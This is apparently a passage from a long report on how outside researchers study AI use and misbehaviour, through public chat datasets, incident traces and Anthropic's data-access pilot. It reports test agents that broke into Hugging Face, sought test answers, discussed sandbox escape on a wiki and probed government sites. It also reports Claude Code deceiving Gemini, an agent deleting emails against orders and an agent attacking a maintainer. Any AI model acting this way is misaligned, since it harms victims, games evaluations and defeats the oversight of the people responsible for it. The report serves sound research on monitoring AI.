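Public conversations let researchers compare different companies' models on the same real prompts. Even the companies can't do this with their own data, because they can't share users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of failures to look for.

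The model rankings were almost identical to those based on published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. Although the two methods were very different, their rankings of the 11 models in both sets had a correlation of 0.97, with 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or refusing at the wrong time. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which is right. If the second explanation is right, an overall Petri score would be a poor measure of rare, dangerous behaviour.

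The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the test with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. A judge from another company would be a better check. No other company provided real failure rates, so agreement with Petri is the only outside evidence that the order is right.

### The AI Observatory

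Some outside researchers want to use public conversations to check the companies' accounts of how people use AI. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, says in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel leads the AI Observatory with Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate. Their team combined 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people, who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

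MINT Research's *An independent AI-use audit finds what company reports miss* describes an audit of conversations from seven existing datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, shared Grok conversations and data from the National Internet Observatory. The team labelled the conversations using 145 features, such as the topic, the style of interaction and whether the use was sensitive. It released the labels without the conversations and submitted a paper, *The AI Observatory*, to the NeurIPS 2026 conference.

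The finding that attracted the most attention came when the team filtered its own collection with a method Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations. The method removed 48% of the conversations, and sensitive subjects were more common among those removed than in Anthropic's analysis.

| Subject | Conversations the filter removed | Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
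| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

Anthropic uses the method in its Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude for work. A conversation about a divorce has little to do with that, so leaving it out is not suspicious. Anthropic told Guo that its reports address the specific questions of the research teams behind them. The company has also published research on personal conversations, including Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment.

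The finding is still a useful warning against treating the Economic Index as a description of everything people do with Claude. Readers who do so would miss many of the conversations that matter most for safety. A policymaker might conclude that AI is mainly an office tool and that emotional harm is a minor concern.

The 48% figure applies only to the Observatory's collection, because the share removed depends as much on who contributed the conversations as on the filter. As an invented example, suppose the filter removes 80% of personal conversations and 10% of work conversations. If 55% of a collection is personal and the rest is work, the filter removes 48.5% of it (0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 10%). If only 25% is personal, the filter removes 27.5%.

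Anthropic's figures suggest the filter would also remove much of Claude's traffic. Its January 2026 Economic Index classified only 46% of consumer conversations as work and the rest as personal or educational. The figures for hate and sexual content are less likely to apply to Claude, because WildChat's anonymous users sent so much of both. Guo raises the opposite possibility, that people withhold sensitive conversations when they donate data. Both biases probably affect the Observatory, and combining seven datasets does not cancel them out.

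The same problem affects its comparisons between companies. The team found that people used Claude more for coding, Gemini for social interaction and role-play, ChatGPT for homework, and Grok for news and politics, and that misinformation was concentrated on Grok. But the different models' conversations came partly from different sources. If people chose to share most of the Grok conversations, these may include more political arguments than private Grok conversations do. A fairer comparison would use conversations from the same people, or at least conversations collected in the same way.

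Changes over time are only slightly easier to interpret within one dataset. In WildChat, conversations grew longer between 2023 and 2025 and contained more small talk, which the team interprets as people increasingly using chatbots for company. Sensitive exchanges became less common, possibly because of stronger safeguards. Both changes could also have come from a change in who used the site, or from new models that write longer replies and encourage more conversation.

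The Observatory is too small to study rare failures. In 24,521 conversations, a failure that occurs three times in 100,000 would appear 0.7 times on average, so researchers would have only about an even chance of seeing it. Because about 5,000 people contributed, one person's unusual habits could also account for every case of a rare behaviour.

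## What can outsiders detect from traces left in public?

Collections like WildChat contain only what people agreed to share, but AI systems also leave traces that nobody planned to publish, such as entries in a victim's security logs or requests recorded by a web archive. Outsiders can study these traces without a developer's permission. In 2026, outsiders used them to uncover several serious incidents, including one in which the developer did not yet know that its models were responsible.

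### What victims see

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. It was already using a language model to pick out the serious alerts from its security software, and a group of related alerts revealed the intrusion. Its staff then used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, which took hours instead of days.

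Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026. The company was sure that autonomous agents had carried out the attack but could not tell which model they ran on. Commercial models had refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator who pasted in attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines instead.

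The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit security flaws. The agents had gone looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI staff had found among the agents' files. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, which is how OpenAI learned of its role in the attack.

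In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI shut down an internal server that agents had taken over, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

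OpenAI therefore had evidence of trouble weeks before Hugging Face did. But the agents were running in a test, without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its products, so even a perfect search of ChatGPT's traffic would have missed them. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

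Victims can miss an intrusion too. The agents at Hugging Face were easy to spot because they were "loud", as ThePrint put it. But after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked records of its own tests and found that its models had accessed three companies' systems. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Techlore.

Victims can judge the damage from an attack better than developers can. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. A developer watching the same attack would have to rely partly on the agents' own claims, which can be inaccurate. Claude, for example, exaggerated its findings in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported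 in 2025.

### Traces on other people's websites

On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The agents kept posting and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They had stopped by 22 June, but returned briefly in July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they left 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they had given themselves. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions.

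The moderator saw within nine days that something was wrong. But TechSpot reports that outside researchers didn't uncover the agents' activity until late August, although the messages had been public all summer. The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, published their findings in early September, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Once people knew what to look for, volunteers found further sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) soon put the total at 12 or more.

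Some of the later discoveries came from urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security threats and publishes many of its results. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from AI agents. Most of the agents seemed to be looking up statistics. In three cases, agents tried to break into the site that held the data after ordinary requests failed. The work came from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, and its partners.

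A week later the team described two more attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), this time using records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Evidence of a link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | Targets, tactics and timing match the DseWiki agents |
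| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Targets, tactics and timing match the DseWiki agents |

The agents sent the Department of Education more than 200,000 requests, apparently trying to answer a public benchmark question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four states. In the Canadian case, they were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of their 899 requests were attempted attacks.

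The Department of Education may not have noticed the attempt at the time. Cable and colleagues told it on 25 September, more than three months later, and a spokesperson then said the department had seen no effect on its services. Who noticed first in Australia is less clear. On the day the first report appeared, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues had seen only attempts that seemed to fail. They think the two accounts probably overlap. If so, the public records may omit the most serious part.

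The two services in Transluce's data recorded only the requests that passed through them, and urlquery.net also allows private scans. The records do not show who sent a request or why, and anyone could add a tag beginning "oai". But Transluce published its data, so other researchers can examine the requests, which they cannot do with the private logs behind most threat-intelligence reports.

### What attackers leave behind

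Investigators sometimes obtain an attacker's own records, as Google did in the case it described in November 2026. An earlier example is a breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, citing the security company Gambit Security, reports that the attacker used Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that roughly 150 gigabytes of data were exposed.

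Barrientos reports in *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* that Claude ran 75% of the attack commands and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 intelligence reports. These figures probably come from the attacker's side, because a victim's logs show which commands arrived but not which model sent them.

Other details are less certain. Engadget says the attack lasted about a month, while Barrientos says it continued into February. Barrientos also says it exposed the data of 195 million citizens, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the number may be a count of records. This kind of evidence also overrepresents careless attackers, since a careful one would not leave such records where a security company could find them.

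Researchers can also set up decoy servers to attract attackers. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* describes servers that look vulnerable and contain features designed to reveal whether a visitor is an AI agent. The project has logged more than 16.6 million interactions, but that number covers everything that contacted the servers, including any ordinary automated scanners, so it is not a count of AI attacks. Decoys will miss attackers who choose their targets carefully.

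### Images that anyone can count

Most chatbots reply in private, but Grok, the chatbot built into X, also replies to public posts. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. The 12 January version of *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20,000 images since 25 December.

The count is second-hand, and it is unclear from the wording whether all 20,000 images were sexualised. The count is also hard to reconcile with their statement that Grok was producing another such image every few seconds. At one every five seconds, Grok would reach 20,000 in about 28 hours, but the count covers more than two weeks. The 20,000 may be a sample or a minimum, or the rate may have risen sharply.

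Outsiders could learn more about Grok's output than about almost any other chatbot's, because Grok posts images publicly on X. They could take a random sample of these images, have people label them, and calculate the share that are sexualised. They would still miss images that users made privately and posts that X had removed before anyone collected them.

Public images also let outsiders check whether a company enforces its rules. xAI, which makes Grok, had said it would suspend users for this behaviour, but Davidson and colleagues say little had been done to stop it.

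### Transcripts that users post

When an AI agent does something alarming, its user may post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for such posts in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions.

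The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. An inexpensive model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored these on a scale up to 9, and 895 received at least 5, the minimum for a credible report. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

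In one incident, Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a video and Gemini refused. Claude Code then claimed that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini agreed to the request. In another, an agent removed hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

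Most of the evidence is weaker than in the matplotlib case. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which the team's rules allow when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Links to shared chats are hard to fake, but screenshots are easy to alter. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude to give doubtful posts lower scores, and they accept that some false ones may remain.

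They checked the scoring on 52 posts. Claude's agreement with the consensus of two experts was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A consensus is easier to agree with because it evens out some of each person's errors, so the higher figure does not show that Claude is a better judge than either expert.

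The method depends on a user noticing what happened, so it can only find deceptions that failed or were discovered later. It will also miss most incidents inside companies that do not let staff post their work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model misreporting its own reasoning, and suggest that this may be too subtle for users to notice.

### Databases built from news reports

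The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect cases of harm involving AI, largely from the news. They make it easy to look up cases involving many companies, but what they contain depends largely on what journalists choose to report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours new or emotional stories with serious, measurable harm. A coding agent that deletes a user's files and lies about it may never reach the news. Incidents can also take days or months to reach a database.

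The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry on the DseWiki case, is dated 6 September, two days after the story broke but more than three months after the agents' first post. An AI system wrote the summary, in which it described the wiki posts and then said that the agents also attacked Hugging Face. Cable and colleagues list these as separate incidents, with the attack on Hugging Face starting more than two weeks after the main activity on the wiki ended. Anyone counting entries would count one incident instead of two.

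### Why the number of reports is not a rate

A count of incidents depends on much more than how often models misbehave. If people hold *N* sessions with AI systems and a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of them, the expected number of reports is:

*R* = *N* × *p* × *d* × *q*

Here *p* is the prevalence of the behaviour, *d* is the chance that someone notices it, and *q* is the chance that they report it where researchers will find it. Outsiders usually know only *R*.

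Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first screen grew by a factor of only 1.7, and the number of negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. The team concludes that scheming-related behaviour may really have increased, because models changed or people used agents more, but accepts that people may also have become more likely to post good evidence. If people ran 2.9 times as many sessions and reported 1.7 times as large a share of the problems they noticed, the count would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the models.

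The increase would still matter in that case, because more sessions at the same rate mean more deleted files. Some behaviour is also serious enough that its rate is not the first concern. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and the attempts on government websites as behaviour that can do harm even if it happens once.

AISI could give a rate for a similar incident because it ran the tests itself. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and AISI later found that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

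### Looking across companies

When an incident involves several companies' models, each developer sees only its own part. Anthropic and OpenAI each had some of the evidence about the Mexican breach because the attacker used both companies' models. When Claude Code deceived Gemini, Google's records would have shown an ordinary request to help people with hearing impairments. The user who posted the exchange could see both sides of it.

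Outsiders can also study attackers who avoid the companies that publish threat reports. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety describes research from Taiwan on Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The hackers mostly used DeepSeek, which is cheap to run and less likely to refuse requests, though some groups also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully. Readers who relied only on Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports would miss most of this activity.

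Models from developers other than OpenAI have also tried to get around websites' restrictions. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past registration and anti-bot checks while taking public benchmarks, apparently without success. In two other listed cases, the investigators could not identify the model or who was running it.

Even when outsiders can identify the model, a log of its actions does not show its reasoning. To learn more about the Hugging Face attack, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

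## What happens when a company lets outsiders put questions to its data?

In 2026, Anthropic invited three outside research groups to study its users' conversations, whereas the researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices studied agents in a test. The groups wrote their own questions about how people use Claude. Claude answered these questions for about 250,000 conversations per study, and the groups received totals and descriptions of clusters without seeing any conversations.

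The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, which tests advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the flaws of a pilot.

### From proposal to published data

Work began in February 2026. Anthropic wrote a guide to Anthropic Insights, the tool it would use, and drew up an agreement with each group. Anthropic could review the research on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, even findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

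Each group then proposed a study and a set of facets, the questions Claude would answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped reword the questions so the tool could handle them, and considered the legal risks. Anthropic says it did not steer the groups towards flattering results.

Next, the groups tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. For each question, the Stanford group labelled ten random conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026). At first the labels matched only 56% of the time. The group reworded the questions until all the labels matched.

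A score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems. If Claude answered a question correctly 74% of the time, it would get ten out of ten about once in 20 attempts (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The group had also adjusted the wording to fit those ten conversations, so the final score doesn't show much about how Claude would do on new ones.

The Stanford group also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. It measured this with normalised entropy, where *p*ᵢ is the share of conversations in category *i* and *K* is the number of categories:

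*H*_norm = −(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *K*

The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. A question about how much was at stake in each task scored 0.75, so it does separate the conversations into groups. The score doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, since labels chosen by rolling a die would score about 1.

After the groups finalized their questions, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them, and Anthropic ran them on real conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied sessions in the programming tool Claude Code. All the conversations came from personal accounts, and METR's came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic paid for the runs. For METR, it chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could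 compare use before and after.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster before sharing the results. They kept most descriptions of misuse, but redacted or removed those that described how users got around Claude's safeguards, and briefly told the researchers why.

| Group | Conversations studied | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
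| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average, and in Stanford's they were more than twice the average size. The Oxford figures also exclude one question whose results Anthropic removed entirely, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

The Stanford group, Shao and colleagues, describes the redactions differently from Anthropic. They say Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. If so, the data would contain no known misuse. Anthropic gives a more specific account, saying it shared most of the misuse it found. Anyone using the Stanford data to study misuse would need to know which description is right.

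The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic published an account of the pilot and released the same aggregate data the groups had received. The Stanford paper followed in November, about nine months after the project began.

### What the studies have found

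Stanford's sample contained 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Claude rated the stakes of the tasks in them, from "ephemeral" (private and easy to undo) to "high stakes" (such as a contract or a regulatory filing). It rated 44% of the tasks "consequential", the second-highest level, and 12% "high stakes".

Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations involving consequential tasks, which is too high. The 56% figure excludes the 34% of sampled conversations that had no task to assess. Consequential tasks therefore appeared in about 37% of all conversations (0.66 × 0.56), and high-stakes tasks in about 8%. That is still a lot of important work, especially in legal and financial conversations, where about 24% of the tasks were high stakes.

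People directed the work and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. People were less likely to use Claude's output unchanged when more was at stake. But the share who substantially reworked the output fell from 60% for consequential tasks to 52% for high-stakes ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%.

Shao and colleagues interpret this change in two ways. They say in their results that people examine Claude's output most closely when the stakes are highest, but they warn in their conclusion that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Someone who asks Claude to explain a contract clause could be checking it for mistakes or preparing to sign the contract as it stands. The researchers would have to read some of the conversations to find out which was more common.

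About half (49.7%) of the conversations contained "friction", anything that slowed the user down. Hallucination, in which a model makes something up, caused 8.3% of these cases, or about 4% of all conversations. Claude probably makes things up more often than that, because a user who believes a false answer carries on without friction. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction led to something useful 81.5% of the time. But people who challenge an answer may already know the subject well, so the figure does not show that a beginner would do as well by challenging Claude.

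The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may have cheered users up, or Claude may have been responding to users who were already cheerful. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation, so its impression of the user could have influenced its rating of the reply. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

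METR had been running experiments to measure how much time coding agents save. Developers had to do some of their work without AI, and more and more of them refused to take part on those terms. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say this probably made AI look less useful than it was. Usage data avoids the problem because nobody has to stop using AI.

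Nobody did the same tasks without AI, so Claude has to guess how long they would have taken. If it guesses 60 minutes for a task that took 20 minutes with AI, the estimated speed-up is threefold. METR checked Claude's guesses against known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated, but a correlation cannot reveal a consistent bias. If Claude's guess were exactly double the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and every speed-up would look twice as large as it was.

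Such a bias would distort comparisons between models less, because it would affect both estimates equally. METR's main early finding, that newer models save users more time than older ones, is one of these comparisons. It could still be misleading if people gave the newer models different tasks. METR and the Oxford group were still writing up their studies when Anthropic published its account in August.

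### The privacy audit

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the data it planned to release. It gave them two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits with an offer of more, and a threat model describing who might attack the data and what would count as a successful attack.

The attacker in this threat model is a competent outsider with access to the best AI models. They know how the tool works and can use anything the public could reasonably obtain, including social media and public records. They succeed if they do any of the following:

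- link an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learn a sensitive fact about such a person
- learn something sensitive about a small group, such as the members of one congregation
- reveal an identifiable organisation's private plans or activities

An attack can succeed without identifying one specific person. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker narrowing a cluster down to 20 real people, which would matter much more if the cluster were about ending a relationship than if it were about swimming.

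The Imperial team did not identify anyone or find any breach of the threat model, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It thinks a private company tool is very unlikely to show up in the same way, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. It will also change how Claude writes descriptions so that they copy less of the original wording, and will itself try the Imperial team's method on future data.

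The audit is good evidence that this release was safe, but it does not show that the tool would be safe without staff checking its output. It also could not test the kind of attack in *CLIOPATRA*, where someone plants fake conversations, because Anthropic had already collected the sample.

Attackers can sometimes work out a number that the tool has hidden. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, which leaves one in the hidden "high" category. The same percentages would reveal less about a cluster of 1,000, where the hidden category could contain 2 to 20 conversations if Anthropic had rounded the percentages to the nearest whole number. Hiding the medium category as well would also help. Readers would then know only that the two hidden categories in the cluster of 100 contained 30 conversations in total, but researchers would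 lose a useful figure.

Anthropic does not consider the recovered number harmful by itself, because it shows only that some anonymous person was very frustrated. To learn anything about a particular person, an attacker would have to know that the person's conversation was in the cluster and was the frustrated one. More detailed data gives attackers more chances to find such a match. The Stanford data shows how each of its 17 facets relates to the others, which gives an attacker 136 pairs (17 × 16 ÷ 2) to search for small numbers.

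### How independent were the researchers?

The Center for Humane Technology complains that researchers need insider contacts even to ask for this kind of access. Every group in Anthropic's pilot received only the finished results, wherever it was based, but Anthropic named existing relationships as a reason for choosing the groups. It held no open competition for critics it did not already know, though it has since published a form for researchers interested in future studies.

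Anthropic chose researchers it trusted, but they did not always agree with it. In May 2026, during the pilot, METR (2026) publicly said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the report's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was too small. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

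METR did that work under separate agreements, and the terms varied a good deal. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic had been able to edit that summary. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes what METR had access to over the 11 weeks of that assessment.

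| METR's work with Anthropic | What METR could study | What Anthropic could change |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-data pilot | Aggregate results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations | Could withhold clusters and review the write-up on four grounds |
| Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model itself, through the API, for ten business days | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Assessment of AI research speed | Internal data on models, computing and staffing; employee surveys; about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

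METR saw the most in the research-speed assessment, but its readers could check the least, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so and to explain whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. In the pilot, METR saw much less, but the public can download the same data it used. Outsiders who want to check a company's claims need both kinds of access, because they can't use public totals to answer a question that depends on internal records, and readers have to take the investigator's word for evidence that is redacted.

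The pilot's agreements gave the researchers freedom over what they asked and concluded. Anthropic also states in its threat model that an unflattering finding is not a privacy harm, so it cannot withhold one on privacy grounds. But Anthropic held the conversation data, drew the samples, ran the questions and decided which results to share. The Center for Humane Technology points out that researchers in this position have to trust that the data is accurate and complete.

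Anthropic's explanation for removing a question from the Oxford study is plausible, since badly worded questions do produce misleading clusters. But the public data contains only what the researchers received, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the missing results were wrong or just unwelcome. An auditor bound by confidentiality could review such decisions and compare a few hundred of Claude's answers with the original conversations.

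Leaving out business customers also limits what the studies can show. Shao and colleagues studied how people work with AI, but their sample contains no one using an employer's business account. A lawyer who drafts contracts with AI could be included only if they used a personal account instead of the firm's. The sample also excludes Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for agents, which account for a growing share of AI use at work.

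Anthropic's own researchers had more freedom to revise their methods than the outside groups did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from a seven-month period. The company's staff often spend weeks rewording questions and rerunning them. Anthropic did not offer this to the outside groups because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The groups had to get their questions right on WildChat, whose users behave differently from Claude's, and then had one run on Claude's data.

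### Was the pilot a first?

Anthropic believes its pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. An obvious candidate for an earlier study is the 2025 research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT. It linked users' survey answers to their accounts, which none of the groups in Anthropic's pilot could do.

But OpenAI's own staff led that work. The paper by Phang and colleagues lists its four OpenAI researchers as primary authors and its seven MIT researchers as contributing authors. The MIT researchers also worked on the accompanying trial, but its participants had signed up for an experiment. So academics had worked with a company's usage data before 2026, but as partners in a study the company led.

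Anthropic's claim holds up if "independent" means that outsiders chose the questions and drew the conclusions, but it is weaker if it means that they ran the whole analysis, because Anthropic collected the data for them. The MIT study also shows that independence and depth do not always go together. The MIT researchers could follow the same people for months and ask them how they felt, whereas the Stanford group could study only separate conversations.

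### Proposals for wider access

In 2024, when no major AI company was known to share usage data with outside researchers, Nicholas suggested three ways to start. Users could donate their conversations, companies could publish usage statistics, or companies could give researchers access to the data. To provide that access, he suggested using secure clean rooms, adding statistical noise, or having the company run queries on researchers' behalf.

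Companies have since tried some of these ideas. OpenAI publishes regular statistics through Signals, and Anthropic has run queries for researchers in a pilot. Nicholas also wanted companies to publish statistics that answer outside experts' questions. For example, if someone became seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, health officials could ask how often people used the chatbot to diagnose that disease. The company might still struggle to distinguish people who were worried about their health from people testing the chatbot after seeing the news.

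Nicholas also wanted research access to have public rules for choosing projects and neutral third parties to approve them. He opposed secrecy agreements covering researchers' findings, and he did not want companies to be able to block a study because it hurt their brand. The written terms of Anthropic's pilot met this last condition, but Anthropic chose the researchers itself.

The Center for Humane Technology thinks separate deals between one company and one research group will never be enough. It wants AI companies to build a shared system that lets researchers put the same question to all of them. It modeled the proposal on Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to monitor the safety of medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records and send researchers only the answers to their queries.

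An AI version could work in much the same way. Suppose researchers wanted to know how often chatbots encourage users to stop taking prescribed medicine. They would write one definition and send it to every company. Each company would apply it to a random sample of its own conversations and report how many cases it found and how many conversations it checked. The researchers could then compare the companies without any company seeing a rival's data.

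Comparing companies' rates of harmful advice would be fair only if the companies measured it equally well. Hospitals and insurers already record diagnoses and prescriptions in standard codes, but a model has to classify conversations before anyone can count them. Suppose two chatbots both gave harmful advice in 1% of conversations, and both companies' classifiers caught every case. If one classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations and the other flagged 1%, the companies would report rates of about 1.1% and 2%, making one chatbot look almost twice as dangerous as the other. Running both classifiers on the same public conversations, labelled by human reviewers, would reveal much of the difference between the classifiers.

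A system like Sentinel would also leave out some of what the Center for Humane Technology says researchers need, such as full transcripts and a way to follow the same users over time. The organisation points to the UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and is open to approved researchers worldwide. Volunteers in a similar study of AI use could provide the detail that a query system would hide, though they may differ from other users.

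Queries could still reveal some changes over time. A company could run a classifier on each user's conversations over three months and report only how many people had become more emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI did something similar with heavy users of voice mode. But following people over time makes their privacy harder to protect. In its threat model, Anthropic assumes that combining studies would not help an attacker much because each study uses a new random sample. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider that assumption if it allowed studies that track changes over time.

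### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

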